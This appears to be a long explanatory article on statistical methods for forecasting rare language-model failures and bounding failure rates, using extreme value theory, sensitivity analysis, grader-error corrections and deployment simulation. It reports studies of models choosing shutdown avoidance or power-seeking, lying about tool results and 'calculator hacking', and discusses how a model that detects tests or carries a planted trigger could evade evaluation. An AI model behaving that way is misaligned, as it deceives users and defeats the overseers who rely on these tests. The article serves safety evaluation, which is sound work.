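The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers use to estimate the size of floods and losses larger than any on record. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its central result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many kinds of data come to follow the same bell curve. For most well-known distributions, the values above a high threshold *u* come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

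Pr(*X* > *x*, given *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + γ(*x* − *u*) / σ)<sup>−1/γ</sup>

The scale σ measures how spread out these values are, and the shape γ describes how quickly large values become rare. If γ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, which means very large values are comparatively common. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(*x* − *u*) / σ), whose logarithm is a straight line in *x*.

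Jones and colleagues assume the last of these and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the maximum of many values follows when γ is zero. They expect this shape by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They treat drawing more queries as similar to training for longer. They offer this as intuition rather than proof, and suggest testing the other shapes in future work.

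The forecast depends heavily on the choice of shape. The next table extends the insulin example with three values of γ, chosen so that all three curves pass through the same highest and tenth-highest probabilities.

| γ | 1,000 questions | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 43% | 89% |

If the company estimated γ from its ten highest scores, the standard error would be about 0.3, so it could not tell which of these rows was right. Using more scores would reduce the standard error, but the lower scores may not follow the limiting shape. Engelke and colleagues describe choosing how many scores to use as a trade-off between bias and variance.

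Even when γ is correct, the scores a test can reach may not lie on a straight line. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) shows that how far one can extrapolate depends on how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape. The normal distribution approaches it slowly. Its γ is zero, but a straight line through the values exceeded by one draw in 100 and one in 1,000 puts the value exceeded by one in a million at 5.38 standard deviations. The true value is 4.75, and only about one draw in 27 million exceeds 5.38.

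### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues could not generate billions of queries, so they simulated deployment on a smaller scale. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about making or handling it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries as the evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not had safety training. To keep costs down, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of generating replies.

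In another set of experiments, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant, and the unwanted behaviour was choosing the misaligned answer.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a typical forecast was off by a factor of ten.

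| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of queries above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

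The baseline does badly because ordinary queries make up nearly all of the sample and so determine the shape of its tail. For harmful information, it also made the more dangerous error of underestimating the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions.

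The paper and Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, both highlight forecasts that used 900 queries to predict behavior over 90,000. Of these, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was less than two percentage points because most of these probabilities were tiny, but an evaluator of rare failures cares about the ratio between the forecast and the true probability.

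In the most realistic experiment, which was also the smallest, the researchers generated 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword. The method's forecasts of the highest probability in deployment were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of a factor of three. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no evaluation query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

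The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations. The longest forecasts also rest on few independent trials, since 100,000 queries contain only one separate deployment set of 90,000. For the chance of at least one failure, the researchers went up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, which cannot add kinds of queries rarer than those already in the set.

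### Predicting the risk of unseen queries

One weakness of this work is that it relies on the probability of a particular sentence. To address this, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, and tested whether those estimates predict the risk of queries outside the evaluation.

They took their 25 rewordings of each harmful request, 7,725 in all, put a random 30% in the evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. If *F*(τ) is the share of evaluated queries whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

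1 − *F*(τ)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of evaluated queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues report that these predictions were reliable at different thresholds. They also say their estimates predict average harm, but the experiment covers only the worst case.

Angell and colleagues had an easier task than Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and nearly every request appeared in both sets, in different wordings. Angell and colleagues also did not fit a tail, so their formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the evaluation. But if none of about 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds a threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share of queries that exceed it is 0.13%. At that share, 5,400 new queries would almost certainly include at least one above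 the threshold.

### Reaching the tail without access to the model

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviours from prompts and replies alone, so their method works for a model that a company rents from another developer. It uses subset simulation, which works towards the failures in stages, rather than extending a fitted line.

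In one experiment, the failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The researchers gave 1,000 random prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, accepted a change only if the response stayed above that length, and so built a new set of 1,000. The top tenth of the new set reached 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the last set, about a third of responses reached 20,000. The probability is the product of the shares:

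0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

This took 3,700 responses. The same number of responses to random prompts would have included only about one failure. Parulekar and Liu also break a rare probability into a product of larger ones, but they use the model's internal activity.

Working in stages requires a scale on which replies get worse gradually, which could be the size of a recommended dose. But if the assistant gives correct advice on all but a few questions, and fatal advice on those, there are no intermediate replies to guide the search.

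Eshra and colleagues also needed to know the probability of every prompt, so they generated prompts artificially. They drew 200 random numbers and used a small "surrogate" language model's numerical representations of tokens to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Changing the surrogate changes which prompts are likely. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as failure rates in deployment. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

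### What the data can check

The difference between surrogates shows how much a tail depends on where the queries come from. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their method adjusts only for the number of queries. Before release, the health company can partly check this assumption by comparing the types of question in different weeks of its pilot, but it can't check whether people will ask different things once the assistant is widely available, or whether some will keep rewording a question until they get a forbidden answer.

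The company can more easily check whether the test reaches far enough into the tail. It could fit the line to 100 of its questions, forecast the highest probability among the other 900 and compare the forecast with the measured value. It could also refit the line with the top 20 or top 50 scores and see whether the forecast changes. In the experiments on harmful information, raising the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, which suggests that 100 queries often do not reach the straight part of the tail. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for red-teaming, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast. A tail that bends downwards, like that of the normal distribution, would produce this pattern.

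These checks apply only within the range of the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which uses the same kind of line, warns that a forecast may be far too low if some kind of task is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one diabetes question in 100,000 contains an unusual abbreviation for insulin, and the assistant fails on 90% of these. The chance that the company's 1,000 questions include one is about 1%. Without one, the ten highest scores would be the same as before and the forecast would still be 8.7 failures in a million questions, even though the abbreviation would add another nine. The forecast would also miss a hidden trigger planted in a model to make it misbehave only on a particular phrase.

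Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. Many lakes have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it do not show where it begins. The company could look for a similar abrupt change in its own product's failures by testing more questions, or by asking engineers and clinicians which unusual inputs might cause a different kind of mistake, but neither would prove that there are no other such changes among rarer inputs.

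### Why the result is not a certificate

The forecast of 8.3% for 100,000 questions has no margin of error. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. A confidence interval would have to account for noise in the elicitation probabilities, the choice of ten top scores, and the unknown γ. The earlier table suggests it would be wide.

Chance also affects which questions users ask. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of estimating a high quantile, the value that only a small share of cases exceeds, for ignoring the randomness of future events. Even if the company knew its line exactly, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 questions would vary between deployments, falling between about 4% and 28% in nine out of ten.

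For a certificate, the company would need an upper limit that includes both kinds of uncertainty, and a reason, independent of the 1,000 questions, to believe that the tail continues in the same way. Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs further assumptions. The product's design could provide one such reason. If a filter blocked every reply that advised stopping insulin, the company could test the filter directly on many such replies, and the company's claim would depend less on the pattern among users' questions.

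If none of its 1,000 random questions has an elicitation probability above 50%, the company can certify with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the tail, that at most about one question in 334 does. The line fitted to the same 1,000 questions gives one in 32 million. The whole difference, a factor of about 95,000, comes from assuming that the line continues.

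## How far the bound moves when the assumptions fail

After 500 emergencies without a failure, the company's upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies was 0.6%. That bound accounts for chance in which emergencies the pilot included, but not for deployed emergencies being harder than the pilot's, kinds of emergency the pilot could not have included, or clinicians misjudging replies. The company can recompute the bound under a stated violation of each assumption. This is called sensitivity analysis.

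### When deployed cases fail more often than tested ones

No data can confirm outcome invariance before release. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, instead ask how large a violation would have to be to change a conclusion. They describe the violation with an exponential tilt:

f(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = 0) ∝ e<sup>η*q*(*Y*)</sup> × f(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = 1)

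As before, *S* = 1 marks the evaluation and *S* = 0 the deployment. The function *q* increases with the outcome, and the analyst chooses η. If η is zero, outcome invariance holds. For a yes-or-no failure with *q*(*Y*) = *Y*, the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by *k* = e<sup>η</sup>. A failure rate of *p* in the evaluation then becomes

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

The company has to apply this formula to its upper bound, because an observed rate of 0% stays at 0% whatever the factor. The next table shows the result for emergencies and the estimated average over all conversations if the same factor applies to every case type. The average starts from the 2.04% that the company estimated with its oversampled test.

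| Factor on the odds of failure | Upper bound for emergencies | Estimated average over all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (outcome invariance holds) | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 13.7% |

A claim that fewer than 1% of emergencies go wrong survives any factor up to about 1.7.

The same model also describes how cases end up in the test or in deployment. If the factor is five, and two conversations have the same measured features but only one ends in a failure, the odds that the failed conversation came from deployment rather than from the test are five times the odds for the other conversation. This could happen if people who joined the pilot described their symptoms more clearly than later users do.

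### Choosing a range for the factor

Steingrimsson and colleagues choose the range by asking how common the outcome could plausibly be in the target population. If *g*(*x*) is the estimated probability of the outcome in the source data and μ is a plausible rate in the target population, they find the *k* for which

average over target cases of [*k* × *g*(*x*) / (1 − *g*(*x*) + *k* × *g*(*x*))] = μ

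They illustrate this with patients who had surgery for coronary artery disease. The source sample was 430 patients who had declined to join a randomized trial, and the target was 337 patients whom the trial had assigned to surgery. They fitted a model to about half of the source sample to predict death within ten years, and evaluated it on the rest. The ten-year risk of death in the source sample was 18.6%, so they considered target risks from half to double that, 9.3% to 37.2%. The corresponding values of η ran from −0.95 to 1.25, which multiply the odds of death by about 0.4 to 3.5.

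Over this range, the model's estimated Brier score in the target population went from 0.11 to 0.27. A score of 0.27 is poor, about the same as predicting an 18.6% risk for every patient in a population where 37.2% die. Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues later published the method in *Biometrics*, with lung-cancer screening as the example.

Their way of setting the range works because doctors can have a good idea of how many patients will die without knowing how accurate the model is. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) goes further and uses a known outcome rate in the target population to fix the factor. For the health company, however, the outcome is the failure itself, and it needs the analysis because it doesn't know its deployed failure rate.

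The company might still find it easier to judge its average failure rate than its failure rate in emergencies. Suppose experience with an earlier product suggests that the average could be at most double the estimate, or about 4.1%. The equation then gives a factor of about 2.2, and the bound for emergencies becomes 1.3%.

This assumes that one factor applies to every type. If the odds of failure were five times as high only in emergencies, the average would rise by about 0.01 percentage points, so even an accurate figure for the average could not rule out the higher odds in emergencies. *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* (2024), which applies a tilt to the effects of political advertising, suggests that experts could replace the single parameter with several. The company could use a separate factor for emergencies, but it would have to justify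 it from what it knows about them.

A factor's meaning also depends on the features it goes with, as *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) warns. Suppose half the conversations of a type fail 1% of the time and the other half 50%, so the type fails 25.5% of the time overall. Multiplying the odds by five in each half raises the overall rate to 44.1%, but multiplies the overall odds by only 2.3. If the company later splits a case type in two, it has to choose its factors again.

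With a more detailed outcome model, the doubly robust estimator loses part of its protection because the tilt formula uses the estimated probability of the outcome. Correct weights can no longer make up for a wrong outcome model. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, their main version still gives the right answer in large samples if the outcome model is correct, even when the weights are wrong. The company's simplest analysis avoids this problem because it needs only one failure rate for each type.

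### When some deployed cases resemble nothing tested

A tilt can make failures more common, but it can't represent a kind of emergency that was missing from the pilot. Suppose the pilot ran in winter and none of its users mentioned heatstroke, but 2% of high-risk conversations after release will be about it. If the company assumes nothing about how the assistant handles heatstroke, it has to allow for failure in every such conversation:

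0.98 × 0.6% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.6%

Economists and statisticians have long used worst-case bounds of this kind, which *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) traces to work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990. The paper splits a population into a part where the data can identify the answer and a part where they can't. It assumes the worst case only for the second part, so the bounds can still be informative.

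*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the same kind of range for an AI agent's success rate. In its artificial example, 20% of cases have no usable data, and the rest contribute 44.5 percentage points to the success rate. The true success rate must then lie between 44.5%, if the agent fails in all the cases without usable data, and 64.5%, if it succeeds in all of them. The true rate was 52.5%. Extending the pattern from short tasks to long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

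For a claim about rare cases, these bounds are often too wide to use. Heatstroke accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 percentage points in the bound, so no number of further tests on chest pain or overdoses can bring it below 2%. To keep a 1% limit, the company could leave at most 0.4% of emergencies uncovered. The average over all conversations is much less sensitive, because heatstroke would make up only 0.01% of them and so add at most 0.01 percentage points.

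The uncovered share also depends on what counts as resembling a tested case. If the company decides heatstroke is similar enough to other emergencies involving confusion and collapse, the uncovered share falls to zero and the bound returns to 0.6%, but only because the company has assumed the similarity is good enough. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* lets the analyst vary the boundary between covered and uncovered cases. A stricter boundary leaves more of the population to the worst case but relies less on estimates from regions with little data.

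An assumption weaker than full similarity can also tighten the bound. Ameur and colleagues show how to replace the extremes of 0% and 100% with narrower limits for the uncovered cases. If clinicians could justify a limit of 20% for heatstroke, the company's bound would be just under 1%. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) obtains such limits from smoothness, the assumption that the average outcome can't change faster than a given rate with distance from the data. For example, if the pilot included users up to age 80 and the failure rate rises by at most one percentage point per year of age, the rate at 90 can be at most ten points higher than at 80. Smoothness is harder to apply to heatstroke because there is no obvious way to measure how different one emergency is from another.

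Collecting data on heatstroke would give a much lower bound than assuming the worst case. If the company collected 30 real heatstroke conversations and saw no failures, a Bonferroni correction for the two groups would give bounds of 0.74% for the emergencies covered by the pilot and 11.6% for heatstroke. The weighted bound would be 0.95%, because heatstroke is a small enough share of emergencies that its loose bound adds little. However, the company can collect those conversations only if it has thought of heatstroke, and even the worst-case bound requires an estimate of the share of emergencies the pilot didn't cover.

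### When the grader makes different mistakes on hard cases

The 0.6% bound also relies on the clinicians' grades. A company can measure a grader's error rates on a calibration sample and use them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the recorded failure rate. Ameur and colleagues calculate what happens when those error rates don't apply to the cases under test. Their result is for success rates, but it has the same form for failure rates.

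Let θ be the true failure rate. On the cases under test, the grader catches a share *s* of the failures and passes a share *t* of the acceptable outputs. In the calibration sample, the corresponding shares are *s*₀ and *t*₀. The grader records a failure rate of

θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *t*)

Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the calibration values and subtracting θ leaves a bias of

[θ(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

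This matters whenever the grader's accuracy varies with the kind of case and the calibration sample has a different mix of cases, even if the grader treats all systems alike.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labeled attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Three automated graders recognized between 84% and 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third of all attempts, but between 18% and 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

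The consequences of violating the assumptions were tested on four partly simulated agents. The correction used error rates that were exactly right for the calibration sample, so any remaining error came from applying those rates outside that sample.

| Method | Average error in the success rate | Largest bias for any agent | How often 95% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction for all agents | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
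| Random human audit, same chance for every case | 2.3 points | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Random human audit, more checks where outcomes were harder to predict | 2.1 points | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

In 250 repetitions, the single correction never put all four agents in the right order. It reverses the order of two agents whenever the difference between their biases favours the weaker one and is larger than the true difference between them.

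Repeating the grading or adding more graders does not generally correct an automated grader's errors. If a grader is usually wrong about a certain kind of case, a majority vote among its answers will be wrong even more often. Three graders can be enough to identify the true success rate without human labels if their errors are independent for cases of the same kind and each does better than guessing. But graders often make the same mistakes, especially if they are built on the same model. In a simulation, the three-grader method's error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders became more dependent, while a 10% human audit kept the error below one point.

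In an audit, the evaluator sets each case's chance of selection, so the weights in the doubly robust estimator are known. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions for individual cases are poor, provided the human labels are correct.

Calibrating the grader separately for each kind of case is another option, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues tested this with 48 combinations of task length, task type and tool use. They found that 600 labels provided enough calibration data for only 21% of the target cases. With 4,800 labels, the share rose to 81%, but the average error was still 7.7 percentage points. Auditing a random 12% of the target cases gave an error of about two points. They still need to test these methods on real agents with automated graders running live.

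### False alarms and missed failures when failures are rare

An error of two percentage points is small if agents succeed in half their tasks, but it is 20 times a failure rate of 0.1%. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate in emergencies is 0.1%. A grader catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly marks 0.5% of the safe ones. The recorded failure rate is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.59%

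About 85% of the recorded failures would be false alarms. With this grader, the assistant would have a 5% chance of passing 500 emergencies without a recorded failure, compared with 61% with a perfect grader. It would typically have three recorded failures, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%.

The correction would need a very precise measurement of the false-alarm rate. If the company had measured the rate at 0.2% on routine conversations, where safe replies are easier to recognize, the corrected estimate for emergencies would be 0.43%, more than four times the true value. If it had measured 1%, the estimate would be negative.

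Landesberg and Narayan recommend a check on up to 200 newly graded replies, but that would probably be too weak here. In a sample of 200 emergencies, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise no false alarms 37% of the time. The company can deal with false alarms more simply by asking a second clinician to review the few replies that the first one flagged.

Missed failures are harder to deal with because they can produce a clean result. If clinicians catch a share *s* of unsafe replies and raise no false alarms, 500 clean grades imply only that θ × *s* is at most 0.6%. The bound on the true failure rate is then

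0.6% / *s*

If clinicians catch 90% of unsafe replies, the bound is 0.66%. At 60% it is 1.0%, and at 20% it is 3.0%. If they never recognize some kind of unsafe reply, the clean result sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

The company can't estimate *s* from its 500 emergencies, because the clinicians found no failures there. It could mix in replies that other clinicians had written to be unsafe, but these might be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes. It could also ask a second clinician to reread a random sample. If the second clinician found no failures either, the reread replies alone would support an upper bound of 3% with 100 replies, 1% with about 300, and 0.6% with all 500. Two clinicians who each catch 80% of unsafe replies would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent. A reply that misleads one experienced clinician may well mislead another, so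 the real figure is probably lower.

These problems can occur together. If clinicians catch 60% of unsafe replies, the odds of failure are five times as high in deployment, and 2% of emergencies resemble nothing tested, the bound rises from 0.6% to 6.7%. The company should also report the bound for each violation separately, so that readers who doubt only some of the assumptions can find the result that applies to them.

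### A condition that is rare in testing and common in deployment

The factor of five and the 2% uncovered share were assumptions that the company chose. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an estimate can be if the evaluator has only test outputs and makes no such assumptions. The system in question behaves differently under some hidden condition, which the evaluator does not record. The result uses four quantities:

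- ε is the share of test cases that meet the condition.
- δ is the larger share of deployed cases that meet it.
- *L* is the difference between the system's failure rates with and without the condition. (In earlier formulas, *L* was the loss on a single case.)
- *m* is the number of cases tested, each drawn independently.

Srivastava proves that, for at least one of two possible systems, any estimate of the deployed failure rate will have an average error of at least

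(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that is identical except under the hidden condition:

1. The chance that none of the *m* test cases meets the condition is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. When none does, the two systems' outputs have the same distribution, so the test contains no information about which system produced them.
2. The deployed failure rates of the two systems differ by at least δ*L*. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is therefore wrong by at least δ*L* / 2.
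3. Suppose a coin toss decides which system the evaluator receives. When the test contains no information, any estimate will be on the wrong side half the time.
4. Multiplying the three quantities gives (δ*L* / 2) × (1/2) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. The error for the worse of the two systems must be at least as large as this average.

For the health company, the condition might be that the user dictated the message, which produces text without punctuation. Suppose pilot users dictated one emergency message in 10,000, but a new voice button raises the share to 10% after release. If the unsafe assistant fails in every dictated emergency and never in the others, then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1. With 500 test cases, the lower limit on the average error is

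(0.1 / 4) × 0.9999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The pilot's 500 emergencies have a 95% chance of including no dictated ones. The company would then see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.6%, although the assistant would fail in 10% of emergencies after release. The 0.6% bound is still valid for emergencies like those in the pilot. The pilot would need about 30,000 emergencies to have a 95% chance of including at least one dictated emergency.

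The evaluator could instead choose the test messages. Srivastava proves that choosing them well can't remove the problem in the worst case, but the bound on this evaluator's error depends on ε instead of δ. With the same numbers, it is only about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava shows that a large error can still remain, using a cryptographic construction in which whoever controls deployment can easily produce inputs that meet the condition, while a tester with realistic computing power can't find one. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester having no access to the function that creates those inputs.

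### Evidence that escapes the limit

The most useful evidence to add is graded output from deployment. If 10% of emergencies after release are dictated, a random sample of 29 emergencies has a 95% chance of including at least one dictated one. The company could collect this sample during a limited release, with clinicians reading each reply before the user sees it.

Srivastava also considers a probe, a tool that detects the hidden condition from the model's internal activity. For a probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the paper's formula requires about 1.5 million deployed cases and as many test cases to estimate the failure rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Even this is probably too few, because the calculation counts all the test cases when estimating the failure rate under the condition, but only a small share of them meet it. Grading about 18,400 random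 deployed conversations would give the same guarantee without a probe. A probe could be more useful for helping choose which inputs to test.

Knowledge about how the product works can also rule out the worst case. Suppose the company can justify assuming that no kind of emergency is more than five times as common after release as in the pilot. The deployed failure rate is then at most five times the pilot's, which puts the bound at about 3%. In the dictation example, the condition becomes 1,000 times as common, so the pilot gives no useful bound. The company could also add punctuation to dictated messages before they reach the assistant, then test that step directly.

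Srivastava says the theorem does not imply that typical models behave like the unsafe system in the proof. That system's weakness appears only under the hidden condition, whereas an assistant that handles dictated messages badly would probably also do somewhat worse with typed messages that lack punctuation, some of which would appear in an ordinary test. The change in how often hard cases occur is easier to believe. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and sold to someone who lives where it snows.

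A model that detects tests would come closest to the worst case, because the condition would be real use. If it detected real use perfectly, ε would be zero and δ would be one, and the limit on the error would be *L* / 4 however many cases the company tested. A model with a planted trigger phrase can also come close if the phrase is common after release. For either kind of model, adding more cases to the same test would not help, so the company would need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

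## Comparing forecasts with what happened after release

An evaluator can check a forecast by measuring the same failures after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this for successive ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method estimates how often a new model will fail by having it answer messages that users sent to the previous one:

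1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of failure and count the failures. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
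5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

A random sample of recent messages reflects the product's current mix of cases, so the forecast doesn't require sorting cases into types and weighting them. The forecast still assumes that users will bring similar conversations to the new model, that the model will behave in the product as it does in the simulation, and that the grader will make the same errors before and after release.

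Before each update, the health company could have the new version answer the 500 emergencies from its pilot and ask clinicians to grade the replies. But this simulation produces only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message would depend on that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting failures per reply. The health company's claims are about whole conversations, so it would also have to simulate the user.

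The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out:

- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
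- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files

They note that their rates best describe the traffic that remains after exclusions. In a health product, the same exclusions could remove many hard cases, because a photograph of a rash is an attachment and a person asking about an overdose may well prefer a temporary chat.

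### Forecast and measured rates

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and nine were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
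|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very good, but the last, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate more than tripled. Chance can't explain the error. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it flagged about three replies, when the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely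 on the method in its current form.

Across 60 forecasts (20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because GPT-5.4's measured rates ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will have a high correlation over that range. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both, but the largest error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the repeated rates.

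The simulation did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the measured rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

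Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and the prompts on seven. Only four of the original 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the researchers reconstructed the forecasts for the other nine after the outcomes were known. Both methods did little better than guessing on the 14 smaller changes, where the simulation was right on eight and the prompts on nine.

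### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later counted. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reported that the simulation successfully predicted the direction of change, but omitted this result.

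A few common failures dominate the average score. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts and lost more on calculator hacking. A test that depends so heavily on three categories could easily miss a modest improvement, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

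For a safety decision, the direction of the errors matters as well. Eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low.

### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, so readers can follow how the results changed. The table shows how often the simulation beat each alternative, with the p-value in brackets.

| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
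|---|---|---|
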